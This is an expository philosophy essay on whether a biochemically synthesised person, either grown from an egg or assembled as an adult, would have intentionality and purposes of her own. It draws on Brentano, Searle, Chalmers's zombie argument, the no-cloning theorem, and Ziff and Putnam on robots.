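# Could an artificially made being think? Intentionality, physical structure and the soul

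## What the question asks

Whether an artificially made being could think is a question in the philosophy of mind, which studies what minds are and how they relate to bodies. Most people now meet it as a question about computers, but it also applies to living bodies. If people made a living human body out of chemicals, would its words mean anything to it, and would it act for reasons of its own? A materialist, who holds that a person is wholly physical, has an obvious reason to say yes. Someone who believes that every human being has a soul needs to explain where this one's soul would come from, or why it would lack one.

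*Artefacts*, part of an online text on AI and philosophy, imagines that people could one day create human beings by biochemical synthesis. These beings would be made of the same kind of DNA-based cells as ours, with no miniature electronics, and we may imagine their physiology to be as close to ours as we like. *Artefacts* suggests that they would quite possibly have pains, emotions, purposes and desires just as we do. Nobody has made such a person, but the thought experiment helps show which of our beliefs about minds lead us to answer yes or no.

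### The grown person and the assembled person

"Biochemical synthesis" could mean two rather different procedures.

Suppose chemists synthesise a cell equivalent to a fertilised human egg, and it develops normally into a baby. As she grows up, she gets rained on and learns to talk from the people who raise her. Call her the grown person. Now suppose a laboratory builds an adult tissue by tissue, with a brain already wired like that of a competent English speaker. Call her the assembled person. On her first day she looks out of the window and says "It is raining." She has never seen rain before, and nobody taught her the word.

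The difference between the grown person and the assembled person does not matter for some purposes, and *Artefacts* does not rely on it. But on several theories of what gives a thought its content, a being's history matters. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, lists two of them among the leading candidates. On a proposal from the philosopher Fred Dretske, an inner state comes to stand for rain because it accompanied rain during a learning period. The assembled person, unlike the grown one, had no learning period. On Ruth Millikan's proposal, what a state stands for depends on its biological function, and the function of a heart or a belief-forming mechanism is what natural selection favoured it for doing. The assembled person's mechanisms have no such history of selection. (It is also a subtle question whether the grown person's synthesised egg cell inherited the functions that evolution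 gave to ours.) So someone could accept that the grown person is talking about rain and doubt that the assembled person is, even if examining their brains today would not explain the difference.

The two cases also differ in how much the makers decide. Those who grow a person start a process and then mostly wait, while those who assemble one choose, connection by connection, what she will want when she wakes and what she will seem to remember of a childhood she never had. If a purpose isn't your own when someone else put it into you, the assembled person has more reason than the grown one to doubt that her purposes are hers.

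### Aboutness

The dispute is over what philosophers call intentionality, which Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, sum up as "aboutness". Unlike a belief about icebergs, an iceberg is not about anything. The term goes back to a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and medieval philosophers used it before the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived the idea in 1874.

Brentano claimed that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*. A person who judges must affirm or deny something, and a person who desires must desire something. This object need not exist. Dennett and Haugeland observe that a person can want a two-ton diamond although there has never been one, but nobody can sit next to a person who does not exist. Brentano thought that all mental phenomena,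 and no physical ones, have an object in this sense.

A more modest definition than Brentano's will serve better here. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), which denies that running a computer program is ever enough for understanding, defines intentionality in a note as the feature that makes "certain mental states" be about, or directed at, things or situations in the world. Unlike Brentano's definition, this one doesn't cover every mental state. It includes beliefs, desires and intentions but excludes a general anxiety that isn't about anything. Pains are disputed. Speaks points out that we feel a pain as being somewhere, so a pain in the foot could be taken to be about the foot. We don't need to settle that dispute here, because the doubts about the synthesised person concern her beliefs and purposes, which Brentano and Searle both count as intentional.

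The word "intentionality" misleads people because it sounds like "intention". An intention is one kind of mental state, the kind that leads to action, but many other mental states also have intentionality, meaning that they are about something. If a woman believes that it rained in Paris last Tuesday, her belief is directed at Paris, last Tuesday and rain, even if she isn't planning anything. If she decides to take an umbrella tomorrow, her decision has intentionality in the same sense as her belief.

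Intentionality is also different from consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be in a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) gives the example of people in dreamless sleep, who sense the position of their limbs and adjust it, presumably without its feeling like anything to them. Searle's undirected anxiety is the reverse case, since it feels like something but, on his view, is about nothing. Such examples show that the two ideas are different, but not that a creature could have one capacity while wholly lacking the other, which philosophers disagree about. *Artefacts* raises the possibility that meaning cannot ultimately be separated from consciousness, because purposes seem closely connected with satisfaction and grief. If that is right, a synthesised person with no inner life would have no purposes in the full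 sense, however purposefully she acted.

Intelligence, in the sense of being good at solving problems, is a third thing. A dull thought about the rain is as much about the rain as a brilliant one. And Searle said that the adding machine on his desk could calculate but had no intentionality. It got the sums right without any thought of numbers. So if a laboratory showed that its synthesised person was clever, it would not yet have shown that her words meant anything to her.

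### Original and derived intentionality

An obvious objection to treating aboutness as a feature of minds is that sentences have it too. The words "It is raining" written on a postcard are about the weather, but nobody supposes that the postcard thinks.

The usual reply distinguishes two ways of having intentionality. A thing has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right, and derived intentionality if its aboutness comes from the people who made it, use it or interpret it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* applies the distinction to books, whose sentences mean something only because of the states of mind of writers and readers. Likewise, the marks on the postcard would mean nothing among people who knew neither English nor any other use for them. My belief that it is raining, by contrast, seems to be about rain whether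 or not anyone interprets it. Searle adds that the same belief can be expressed in any number of sentences in different languages, so it can't consist in having a certain shape, as a written sentence does. He says it is the belief it is because of its content and the conditions under which the world would satisfy it, in this case that it is raining.

Dennett and Haugeland use the example of a drinks machine to show how much derived intentionality depends on what a thing's users want. When someone puts a quarter into an American drinks machine, the machine enters a certain physical state, which we might describe as registering a quarter. Sometimes a metal slug puts it into the same state, and we say it has made a mistake. If the machine is shipped to Panama, where for some years the authorities issued a coin, the quarter-balboa, that such machines could not distinguish from a quarter, the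 same state counts as registering a quarter-balboa, and the American quarter counts as a slug. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but what its states are "about" and which of them are errors have changed because its owners want something different from it.

When the assembled person remarks at the window that it is raining, her words mean something to you whatever is going on in her, because you speak English. In that sense a parrot could tell you that it was raining. The question is whether her words also express a belief of hers. In his Gifford lecture *The Origin of the Soul*, the philosopher Anthony Kenny builds this requirement into his definition of a mind as the capacity to acquire the ability to use symbols in such a way that one's own activity gives them their meaning. Since this is a capacity to acquire an ability, babies have minds before they can say anything, and a newborn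 grown person could have one in the same way. The assembled person is harder to place, because she seems to have the ability already, but no activity of hers has yet given a meaning to anything.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived intentionality because he regards our own supposedly original intentionality as a product of natural selection. If he is right, nobody has original intentionality, and we should ask whether the synthesised person has as much intentionality as other people.

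### Made by craft, or existing by nature

Both versions of the synthesised person look like artefacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard philosophical definition, which has three conditions. Somebody must produce the thing intentionally, which excludes the shavings from a woodcarver's knife. They must modify some material to make it, which excludes a stick you pick up and throw for a dog. And they must make it for a purpose, which excludes the scraps from a sheet of paper you tear up for no particular reason, even though you made them deliberately.

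The definition descends from Aristotle. He contrasted things that exist by nature, which have their origin and their source of change in themselves, with things that exist by craft, whose origin lies in the craftsman and in the form that he has in mind. An oak grows, and its growing is its own doing. A table gets its shape from a carpenter who thought of that shape beforehand, and once he stops work the table does nothing further towards being a table. Aristotle also doubted whether things made by craft exist in the full sense in which living things do. (The doubt comes back when later Aristotelians speak of a substantial form, the form that makes a thing the kind of thing it is, and identify the soul with it.)

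The synthesised person seems to be both an artefact and a natural thing. Her makers produced her intentionally, from altered materials, and presumably for a purpose, if only to see whether it could be done, so she meets the three conditions for being an artefact. Yet she breathes, digests food and heals when she cuts herself, all without a craftsman, so by Aristotle's contrast she is natural because she has her source of change in herself.

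The grown person is easier to classify than the assembled one. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, defends the view that something is an artefact of a given kind only if it is the successful product of an intention to make a thing of that kind. He distinguishes this from merely existing because of someone's intention. If I plant an acorn, the resulting oak depends causally on my intention, but that intention is no part of what it is to be an oak. The grown person seems much like the oak, as does any child whose parents planned to have one. The assembled person is closer to a table, since her makers must have had the whole adult form in mind before they began, though she stops resembling a table once her heart starts.

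The word "artefact" can't decide anything at this point, because the line between artefacts and natural things is blurred even in much more ordinary cases. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, used seedless grapes to argue that a domesticated plant serves us and propagates itself through the same activity. He concluded that "artefact" is no use as a theoretical term. It can still be a useful label for a thing that someone made on purpose. Both synthesised people are artefacts in that sense, but whether anything follows about their minds remains to be argued.

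### Physical duplicates and supervenience

Two things are physical duplicates if they have the same chemical and physical structure now, down to every molecule, even if they came to have it in quite different ways. In principle, the assembled person could be a duplicate of some woman who was born in the usual way. The grown person would hardly be anyone's exact duplicate, any more than identical twins are at forty, but she would have the same kind of structure as the rest of us.

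Metaphysicians discuss several such cases in which nobody makes the object. In one that Juvshik discusses, swamp gases happen to form an object exactly like his 2006 Honda Civic. Some philosophers think this object is plainly a car. Juvshik thinks it isn't, because nobody intended to make one. If he is right, two things can be alike in every internal respect even though only one of them is an artefact.

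We can ask the same about minds, using the technical term "supervenience". The mental supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. A newspaper photograph supervenes on its dots in this way, because you cannot change the picture without changing some of the dots. If the mental supervenes on the physical, the physical facts fix the mental ones, but minds need not be made of matter. Someone who thinks that brains produce a separate, non-physical mind by strict law could accept supervenience.

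Whether a duplicate of a person must share her thoughts then depends on which physical facts we mean. If we mean only the facts about a person's body as it is now, then a duplicate of a woman who believes that it is raining believes it too, even though the duplicate has no past. If we also include the person's history and surroundings, two duplicates may differ in what they think without violating supervenience, because their histories or surroundings differ physically. We already know that derived intentionality can depend on such facts. The drinks machine in Panama has the same insides as it had in the United States, but its states count as being about different coins. Philosophers disagree about the assembled person largely because they disagree about whether original intentionality also depends on history and surroundings.

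### Three questions

The case raises three questions that people tend to run together:

1. Does being made by someone rule out having a mind?
2. Does having the same structure as a human organism guarantee having one?
3. Could something with a different structure have one?

People who answer yes to the question about making usually have computers in mind. According to *Artefacts*, they reason that a machine does whatever it does because we designed it to, so its goals are really ours and its symbols mean only what we take them to mean. Dennett and Haugeland remark that this is a persuasive theme and not really an argument. In the discussion after Kenny's lecture, the chemist and cognitive scientist Christopher Longuet-Higgins took the opposite view, arguing that a system's origin should make no difference to how we interpret its behaviour once it exists. *Artefacts* uses the synthesised person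 as a counterexample, since she is an artefact and surely could have purposes of her own. But the reason it gives for thinking so is that she shares our physiology exactly, so the counterexample depends on the assumption that our physiology is enough for having such purposes.

The question about guarantees puts that assumption in doubt. Searle thinks it obvious that a man-made nervous system sufficiently like ours would think. The theories that tie content to a learning period or to natural selection give a reason to doubt this, at least for the assembled person. So does the belief that a human mind requires a soul, which no arrangement of chemicals can supply.

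Searle allows that Martians might have intentionality even though their brains are made of different stuff. He treats this as an empirical question, like whether something with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. The synthesised person can't help answer it, because she is built like us.

The answers are independent of one another, with one exception. If human structure guarantees a mind, then being made cannot rule a mind out, because people might make something with that structure. A person could consistently hold that the assembled woman at the window understands every word she says and that nothing made of silicon ever will. Someone who thinks that meaning requires a history of learning could hold the reverse, that a silicon machine with years of experience might know what rain is while the woman, on her first morning, might not.

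## The argument that a physical copy of an organism would think

Besides its longer argument against computer programs, Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* argues that people could in principle build something that understands. Towards the end, Searle asks whether a man-made machine could think. He thinks the answer is obviously yes if its nervous system is "sufficiently like ours", with neurons, axons, dendrites and the rest, because anyone who can exactly duplicate the causes could duplicate the effects.

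Searle sees no conflict between this and his attack on programs. He thinks he understands English because he is an organism with a certain chemical and physical structure, not because of any program his brain runs. A program reproduces only a pattern. In an interview with Almond (2009), Searle gives the example of digesting a pizza. A computer could model the process down to the last molecule, but it couldn't digest a real pizza. A physical copy of a stomach could, because it would contain real acid. The assembled person is like the copied stomach, so Searle's objection to computers gives him no reason to doubt that she thinks.

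We can set out his argument as follows:

1. In human beings, certain brain processes are enough to produce intentionality.
2. The copy's brain has processes of the same kind.
3. The same causes have the same effects.
4. So the copy has intentionality.

The premise that the same causes have the same effects is the safest of the three, but only because it rules out so little. A match lights when you strike it in air but not in a vacuum, so "the same causes" has to mean everything that contributes to the effect. Someone who thinks the copy would lack a mind can therefore accept the premise and say that the copy is missing one of the causes, such as a soul.

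Chance complicates the principle slightly. One of two identical radioactive atoms may decay today and the other in a thousand years, so in such cases the same causes give only the same probabilities. A duplicate of a woman might therefore start thinking about lunch while the original was still thinking about the rain. This would be a problem for Searle only if chance also determined whether a healthy, working brain had any thoughts at all, and we have no reason to believe that.

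### Are brain processes enough?

Searle starts from the claim that brains are enough for thought, and writes, "I assume this is an empirical fact". It is empirical because it concerns what actually causes what, so observations could count for or against it. But Searle does not try to prove it. His main argument is about programs, and for this claim he offers only comparisons with lactation and photosynthesis.

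He made the same claim on BBC radio a few years later, in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (Searle, 1984), the second of his Reith Lectures. He said that the behaviour of elements of the brain causes mental processes, and that these processes are also features of the structure those elements make up. He thought this agreed with ordinary biology, but called it "very much a minority point of view" because most of his colleagues preferred to compare the brain to a digital computer.

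Plenty of evidence shows that thought depends on the brain. Anaesthetics interrupt it, strokes can take away a person's speech, and alcohol can change almost anyone's judgement. But Searle needs to show that brain processes are enough for thought, and dependence doesn't establish that. Violin music depends on the violin, but a violin alone doesn't produce music. To show that brain processes are enough, we would want a case in which they occur without anything else that might matter. Ordinary people don't provide one, because everyone we have ever met has also had an ancestry, an upbringing and, if there are such things, a soul.

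The argument would be easier to assess if we knew how the brain produces thought. Cook (1986), in *Some Reflections on the 1984 Reith Lectures*, objects that although we can explain how a mass of H2O molecules makes up liquid water, we know nothing about how neurons could produce a sensation or an intention by firing. Searle told Almond that we don't know how brains cause consciousness, but insisted that they do. His position is reasonable, since people knew that willow bark eased pain long before anyone could explain why. Still, we can't yet explain thought the way we can explain liquidity. Once we understand how the molecules slide past one another, we can see that nothing further is needed to make the water liquid.

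One part of Searle's assumption has strong support even from people who reject materialism. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, accepts in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that the physical world is more or less causally closed, meaning that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. If so, the assembled person's lips and tongue would form the words "It is raining" for the same physical reasons as anyone else's, but it is a further step to say that she means something by them.

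We take that further step all the time with animals. Searle says we credit dogs and monkeys with beliefs and desires because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see that they are made of much the same stuff as we are. Both reasons would apply more strongly to the assembled person than to any dog. I think it is therefore reasonable to expect her to have a mind, but this is an extrapolation. Unlike her, a dog has parents and grew up from a puppy, and if either turned out to matter, the comparison would fail.

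### What "under certain conditions" lets in

Searle says only that human structure can produce thought "under certain conditions", and he doesn't say what they are.

Some of the conditions for thought must be mundane. A brain needs oxygen and warmth, and a few seconds after death it still has nearly all its structure. Perhaps a person also has to be awake, at least for some kinds of thought. These conditions don't undermine the argument, because they are facts about the present state of the body. If the laboratory copies a living, waking woman and keeps the copy's heart beating, the copy will meet them too.

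But the same phrase could cover other conditions. Searle's list of what the structure can produce includes learning and understanding as well as perception. A newborn baby has a human brain but doesn't understand English, and we would ordinarily say this is because nobody has taught her yet. One could say that learning matters only because it changes the brain's structure, leaving connections that a laboratory could put there directly. Or one could say that a word comes to mean rain for someone partly because of her dealings with rain, or with people who use the word. The conditions would then include facts about her past that no examination of her brain would reveal.

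On this second reading, premise 2 could be true of the assembled person without showing that she understands anything. Her brain would have the same processes as ours, but without the conditions under which ours produce understanding. The grown person doesn't have this problem, because her childhood gives her whatever the rest of us gain from experience and company.

For this reason, I think it matters how the phrase is read. The argument is strong for both synthesised people if the phrase covers only the body's present state, but if it also covers the body's history, the argument is strong only for the grown person and leaves open whether the assembled one would think.

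### How exact must the copy be?

Searle uses two different standards. He speaks of a nervous system "sufficiently like ours" and then immediately of duplicating the causes exactly. If an exact copy were needed, the laws of physics would be an obstacle to making one.

According to quantum mechanics, no machine can make an exact copy of an arbitrary unknown state. Physicists call this the no-cloning theorem, and the main idea takes only a little algebra. Suppose a machine takes in a particle in state A together with a blank particle, and gives out two particles in state A. Suppose it does the same for state B:

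A × blank → A × A

B × blank → B × B

A quantum particle can also be in a combination of the two states, which we can write as A + B if we leave out a numerical factor. Quantum mechanics requires the machine to act on each part of a combination separately, so it would do this:

(A + B) × blank → A × A + B × B

But two good copies of the combination would be:

(A + B) × (A + B) = A × A + A × B + B × A + B × B

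The machine's output lacks the two middle terms, so a machine that copies A and B correctly can't also copy their combination correctly. Measuring the particle first doesn't help, because measuring a single particle generally disturbs its state without revealing everything about it.

The no-cloning theorem rules out a device that takes in a woman whose quantum state is unknown and produces two women in exactly that state. It doesn't rule out making something in a state we have chosen, or two things being in the same state by coincidence. So an exact duplicate of a living woman is possible in principle, but nobody could reliably make one from her.

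Searle's argument doesn't depend on making an exact copy. The exact state of your brain changes many times while you read this sentence, and you can still think. Your neighbour can think too, even though their brain differs from yours much more than yours has changed in the last moment.

Almond asked Searle how he knows that the physical requirements for consciousness aren't so specific that only his own brain meets them. Searle replied that this isn't self-contradictory but isn't a real possibility, because other people and animals also have the mechanisms that produce consciousness in him. If he is right, those mechanisms work despite the variation among healthy human brains, so a man-made brain that resembled yours as closely as your neighbour's does would be similar enough to produce consciousness.

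This also gives "sufficiently like ours" a meaning. Otherwise, the phrase might just mean "like enough to think", which would make Searle's claim true by definition.

Copying a particular person's thoughts would be harder than making someone who thinks. If the laboratory got some of the connections wrong, the assembled woman might remember the wrong school or be unable to finish a sentence, but most such mistakes wouldn't be a reason to say that she had no mind. The people who grow a person don't face this problem, because they aren't trying to reproduce anybody's memories.

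### Under our laws, or under any laws?

Even if all the premises are true, the strength of their conclusion depends on how we understand supervenience. If the mental supervenes on the physical, there can be no mental difference without a physical one, and that "can" has a weaker and a stronger reading.

On the weaker reading, the laws of nature rule out the difference. Chalmers calls this natural supervenience, and we can call it lawful supervenience. His example is a gas. If you have a fixed quantity of an ideal gas, its temperature and volume settle its pressure, according to the formula

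*pV = KT*

where *p* is pressure, *V* is volume, *T* is temperature and *K* is a constant. No two such samples in our world have the same temperature and volume but different pressures. Chalmers points out, however, that there is nothing contradictory about a world in which *K* has a different value. The pressure follows from the temperature and volume only because the laws are as they are.

On the stronger reading, called metaphysical supervenience, the difference is impossible whatever the laws might have been. Chalmers argues that this is the same as logical supervenience, where "logical" possibility covers anything we can coherently describe, but many materialists distinguish the two. Biological facts plausibly supervene on physical facts in this stronger sense. If you fix the position and behaviour of every particle in a world that contains a living kangaroo, you also fix that the kangaroo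 exists and is alive. Chalmers says that not even God could have made a world physically identical to ours but biologically different.

So there are two claims we might make about physical duplicates of thinking people:

- **The lawful claim:** every duplicate that could exist under the actual laws of nature has a mind.
- **The metaphysical claim:** every possible duplicate has a mind, whatever the laws of nature are.

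The metaphysical claim implies the lawful one, but the lawful claim could be true without it. Philosophers have focused mostly on the metaphysical claim, because whether materialism is true depends on whether something like that claim is true.

### The zombie argument

In philosophy, a zombie is a being physically identical to a conscious person but without conscious experience. Chalmers imagines his own zombie twin looking out of a window at the trees and eating a chocolate bar. The twin says the chocolate is good, and its brain does everything Chalmers's brain does, but the twin experiences nothing.

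Chalmers argues that such a creature is logically possible. He can find no contradiction in its description, any more than in that of a mile-high unicycle, and he thinks anyone who claims there is one should show where it lies. To make the idea easier to accept, he borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Block, in which every person in China plays the part of one neuron, radio links replace the connections between neurons, and the whole population runs a body as a brain would. Chalmers suspects that this arrangement would have experiences, but his argument requires only that it makes sense to say it wouldn't, and he thinks it does. If there is no contradiction in that case, it is hard to see how replacing the people with neurons could create one.

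The argument against materialism then has two premises. The first is that there are conscious experiences in our world. The second is that there is a possible world physically identical to ours in which the facts about experience in our world do not hold. It concludes that the facts about experience are further facts beyond the physical ones, and so materialism is false. Chalmers illustrates this with an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which God, after settling all the physical facts, still had to decide whether there would be any experience.

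If this argument works, it refutes the metaphysical claim, at least for conscious minds, but it does not refute the lawful claim. Chalmers accepts the lawful claim about experience. He says it remains as plausible as ever that if something in the actual world replicated his physical structure, it would replicate his experience too. On his view, basic laws of nature connect physical processes with experience, and they apply to the copy as they do to him. According to Chalmers, even Searle allows that a zombie duplicate is logically possible, while holding that in our world the brain causes consciousness.

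The zombie argument also may not bear on intentionality. By definition zombies lack experience, but the definition leaves open whether they have beliefs. Chalmers thinks his zombie twin would still perceive trees in the sense that matters for explaining behaviour. He cannot conceive of a world with the same physical facts and experiences as ours in which people's thoughts are about different things, so he suspects that any special difficulty about intentionality comes from consciousness. A zombie may really believe that it is raining if a thought can be about rain without any experience. But if meaning depends on consciousness, as *Artefacts* suggests it might, a zombie that said "It is raining" would mean nothing by it.

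The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* describes a zombie that smells roasting coffee and says it loves the smell. The zombie isn't lying, since it isn't trying to deceive anybody. But is it mistaken, or is it saying something true about a state that isn't an experience? Some critics think no answer is satisfactory, and take that as a reason to doubt that we have really conceived of a zombie.

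### A materialist reply

The most common materialist reply to the zombie argument is that something can be conceivable and still be impossible. A materialist therefore doesn't have to find a contradiction in the idea of a zombie.

Before people knew any chemistry, they could coherently suppose that water was something other than H2O, and they could not have discovered otherwise by thought alone. But given that water is H2O, water without H2O is impossible, because it would be H2O without H2O. Philosophers such as Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin say the same about experience. If pain is identical to a certain brain state, then a body with that brain state and no pain is impossible, even though we could not discover this by thought alone.

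The philosopher Brian Loar argues that zombies seem possible because we have two very different ways of thinking about the same state. We can recognise pain by having it, or describe it as neuroscientists do, and we can't tell from either concept that both refer to the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as asking why two distinct concepts must refer to two distinct properties.

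Chalmers disputes the comparison to water. He thinks that when we imagine water that isn't H2O, we are imagining something possible, a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemistry, and misdescribing it as water. He concludes that when we imagine a zombie, we must also be imagining something possible. In later work he allows materialists one reply, that physics describes only how matter behaves, and that matter also has an inner nature which accounts for experience. A zombie that shared our structure but not this inner nature would not be a full physical duplicate. Many materialists do not want to adopt this view.

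The philosopher Keith Frankish has a neater objection. He asks us to imagine "anti-zombies", duplicates of ourselves that are conscious because of the physical facts alone. These seem conceivable too. But if both zombies and anti-zombies were possible, the same physical facts would be both enough for consciousness and not enough for it. So either one of them isn't conceivable, or we can't infer that something is possible from being able to conceive of it. Chalmers takes the first option and denies that anti-zombies are conceivable. I don't find an anti-zombie any harder to conceive of than a zombie, so I think the objection seriously weakens the zombie argument, though someone who already shares Chalmers's intuitions need not accept it.

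### What a laboratory needs

The makers of the assembled person don't need to settle this dispute, because they work under the laws of our world. If the lawful claim is true, they can predict that the woman they assemble will have a mind without considering worlds in which she wouldn't, just as a chemist filling a cylinder with gas can predict the pressure without considering worlds in which *K* is different.

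This holds even if Chalmers is right that experience is something beyond the physical. Suppose God had to do extra work to add experience, and did it by making a law that connects brains of a certain kind with experience. That law would apply to every new brain of that kind, whether parents or anyone else made it. So a materialist and a dualist like Chalmers make the same prediction about the woman at the window.

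But the lawful claim still needs support, and the zombie argument's failure to refute it provides none. Our evidence is that people with working human brains have minds, and we have observed this only in people who were born and grew up. Chalmers calls it very likely that physically identical creatures have the same experiences, but he does not claim to have tested this in creatures that came about in any other way. The laboratory would be relying on the link between minds and present physical structure, and assuming that being born and growing up makes no difference.

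### Hormones and banknotes

That assumption is safe for many things. Adrenaline from a factory makes your heart beat faster, just as adrenaline from your own glands does. The effect depends on the molecule's present shape, since a mirror-image version is much weaker, but nothing in your body responds to where the molecule came from.

A forger's banknote could match a real one down to the last molecule and still be a forgery, because the central bank didn't issue it. Chalmers likewise points out that an exact replica of the *Mona Lisa* would be worth much less than the original, because Leonardo didn't paint it. In his terms, such properties do not supervene *locally*, on the physical makeup of the thing itself, though they may still supervene *globally*, on all the physical facts about the world, including its past.

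Searle's argument fails when applied to the forged banknote. The forgery has the same structure as a real note, and the same causes have the same effects, so it will feel the same in your hand and burn at the same temperature. It doesn't follow that the forgery is a banknote, because being a banknote isn't one of the effects of paper and ink, and having the structure of a real note isn't enough to make something one. When Searle says that brain processes are enough for intentionality, he is assuming that having a thought about rain is an effect of physical structure, as speeding up the heart is, rather than a status like being legal tender.

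In defence of this, he told Almond that money exists only relative to people's attitudes, whereas consciousness and digestion don't depend on what anyone thinks of them. This seems right, and original intentionality is like consciousness and digestion in this respect.

But it doesn't show that intentionality depends on present structure alone, because a thing's history can matter even when nobody's attitudes do. Chalmers gives the example of a kangaroo, which must have the right ancestors. If a laboratory assembled an animal exactly like a kangaroo, it would hop and eat grass, but on this way of classifying animals it would not be a kangaroo, whatever anyone thought about it. Belief could depend on history in the same way. The woman at the window might then have everything that present structure can give her, perhaps including the look of the wet glass and a readiness to learn from it, but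 it would still be an open question whether her word "rain" was yet about rain.

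## Whether a made thing can have purposes of its own

Both synthesised people differ from the rest of us in one fact about their past: somebody made them, presumably for a reason. Many people think this alone would stop a thing from having a mind. Their argument, which *Artefacts* sets out before replying to it, goes roughly like this:

1. An artefact has no purposes except those of the people who made it or use it.
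2. Something can mean things by its symbols only if it has purposes of its own.
3. So an artefact means nothing by its symbols.

We can call this the argument from borrowed purposes. It is most persuasive when applied to computers. A payroll program works out wages only because an employer wants to pay people. People who accept the argument apply it even to a computer produced by many generations of computers designing computers, because humans made the first ones.

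Kenny gives a good defence of the premise linking meaning to purposes in *Fourth Lecture. Determinism and Mind*, another of his Gifford lectures. He says that to mean something by a word, a speaker has to intend to produce some effect with it, so only an agent that can choose and pursue goals can give a symbol its meaning. He imagines computers cut off from all human contact but still producing the output that we now read as English. He thinks this output would no longer be a use of language, because it was one only through its connection with our lives.

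The biologist C. H. Waddington objected in the discussion that slaves can't select their own goals, yet they use language well enough. Longuet-Higgins added that if you asked him to move and he picked up his chair and moved, he would have understood you, even if he were a robot that had chosen none of its goals. Kenny replied that a speaker needn't choose every goal but must be capable of choosing long-term ones. A slave surely has that capacity, even if her owner lets her use it very little. Besides the purpose he has for her, she has purposes of her own that he may know nothing about, such as escaping.

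### The purpose of a thing and the purposes it has

The slave's situation suggests a confusion in the premise that artefacts have only their makers' purposes. The purpose *of* a thing is what somebody made it or keeps it for, while the purposes a thing *has* are what it is trying to do or wants to happen. A corkscrew has a purpose only in the first sense, because it is for opening bottles but doesn't want anything.

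Suppose a couple have a son with a blood disease, and they conceive a daughter partly because cells from her umbilical cord could cure him. They may achieve that purpose while she is still a baby. She goes on to want milk, then a bicycle, and at nineteen to study law in another city. Nobody would say that these wants were really her parents', or explain them by the plan to cure her brother. If he falls ill again and needs bone marrow, she may gladly give it or refuse, and either way she will make up her own mind about a purpose that began as theirs.

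The daughter shows that a person can exist for someone else's purpose and still have her own. She isn't an artefact, though, since her parents chose to have her but chose very little about her. So *Artefacts* relies on the synthesised people to show that being an artefact does not in itself prevent a thing from having intrinsic goals. Those who deny that a synthesised woman has a mind usually say that she lacks a soul or the right past. On either view, a woman whom nobody had made would also have no mind if she lacked the same thing.

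The assembled person is the harder case, because her makers choose her wants. Suppose they need someone to catalogue mosses, so they wire her brain to love mosses. She wants to look at moss for its own sake, and would still want to if they cancelled the project. Their plan explains why she has this want, just as an aunt's gift of a microscope might explain a botanist's interest in plants, but it doesn't make the want theirs.

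*Artefacts* distinguishes goals of output from goals of satisfaction. Suppose a medical expert system, a program that suggests diagnoses, asks whether a patient has a fever. If you ask why, it may give the hypothesis it is checking, and if you ask why again, it may give some higher goal. These explanations end with the goal of producing the answer you requested. A doctor who asks about the fever may also want to ease the patient's suffering, or may find the case fascinating, and the woman in the wood has goals like the doctor's.

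None of this shows that computers have such goals. *Artefacts* doubts that an ordinary digital computer could have more than a thin sort of intentionality, since it only takes in symbols, rearranges them and sends them out. Sensors and limbs might deepen its intentionality, but they would also make it less of a pure computing system. This doubt is about what computers do, so it would apply equally to a computer that grew on a tree.

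### Ziff's robots and Putnam's reply

The philosopher Paul Ziff argued in 1959 that robots can't have feelings, partly because they do what people program them to do. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) quotes his remark that what a robot does depends on "the whim of the man who makes it". Its maker could have it act tired after lifting a feather, or cry out in pain at a caress. So if a robot groans after carrying a piano upstairs, we can't tell from the groan whether it is tired, only what its maker thought a tired thing should do.

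In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) replies to two arguments of this kind, though he doesn't attribute them to Ziff. The first compares a robot to a gramophone record. When we laugh at the robot's joke, we are supposedly enjoying the programmer's wit, just as we enjoy the musicians' playing and not the record itself. The second is that a robot has no real character, because someone could reprogram it at any time to behave in the opposite way.

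Putnam answers the comparison with a record by describing a robot that learns. It begins as helpless as a baby and picks up our culture by growing up among people. When it eventually makes a joke, the joke is new to its programmer, who invented a system that could one day produce new jokes. To address reprogramming, Putnam imagines a brain operation that changes a criminal into a good citizen. If the operation left the man able to learn and develop, perhaps even back into a criminal, it would not have made him a monster. A robot with the same psychology as ours could be reprogrammed only to the extent that we can.

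Putnam's most important objection applies to both arguments. They rely on the facts that someone made the robot and that it is a deterministic physical system whose behaviour its maker selected beforehand. Human beings merely happen not to be like this. If we discovered that we too are artefacts, and that our superintelligent makers had anticipated everything we would ever say, the arguments would imply that we aren't conscious. Someone who learned that she was such an artefact might be horrified, but she could hardly infer that she felt nothing.

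Ziff's feather example does show that a groan on its own is poor evidence of tiredness if a maker can attach any behaviour to any cause. We have more evidence in the case of the assembled woman, since she has the muscles and nerves that get tired in the rest of us.

Ziff also argued, without relying on programming, that only living things can literally have feelings and that robots aren't alive. *Why Machines Can Neither Think nor Feel* (1994) quotes his remark that "There could be a broken-down robot but not a dead one". *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* develops the idea. Animals need food and water, and injury threatens them, so their purposes come from the kind of living thing they are. Any motives an engineer built into a robot would be the engineer's own.

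Even if this argument rules out purposes in robots, it doesn't apply to the synthesised people, because they are alive. They get hungry and will eventually die. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* includes direct descent from earlier cells among the marks of living cells, and the grown person's first cell lacked this mark. But the paper requires only that a living thing have enough of the usual marks, and she has nearly all of them.

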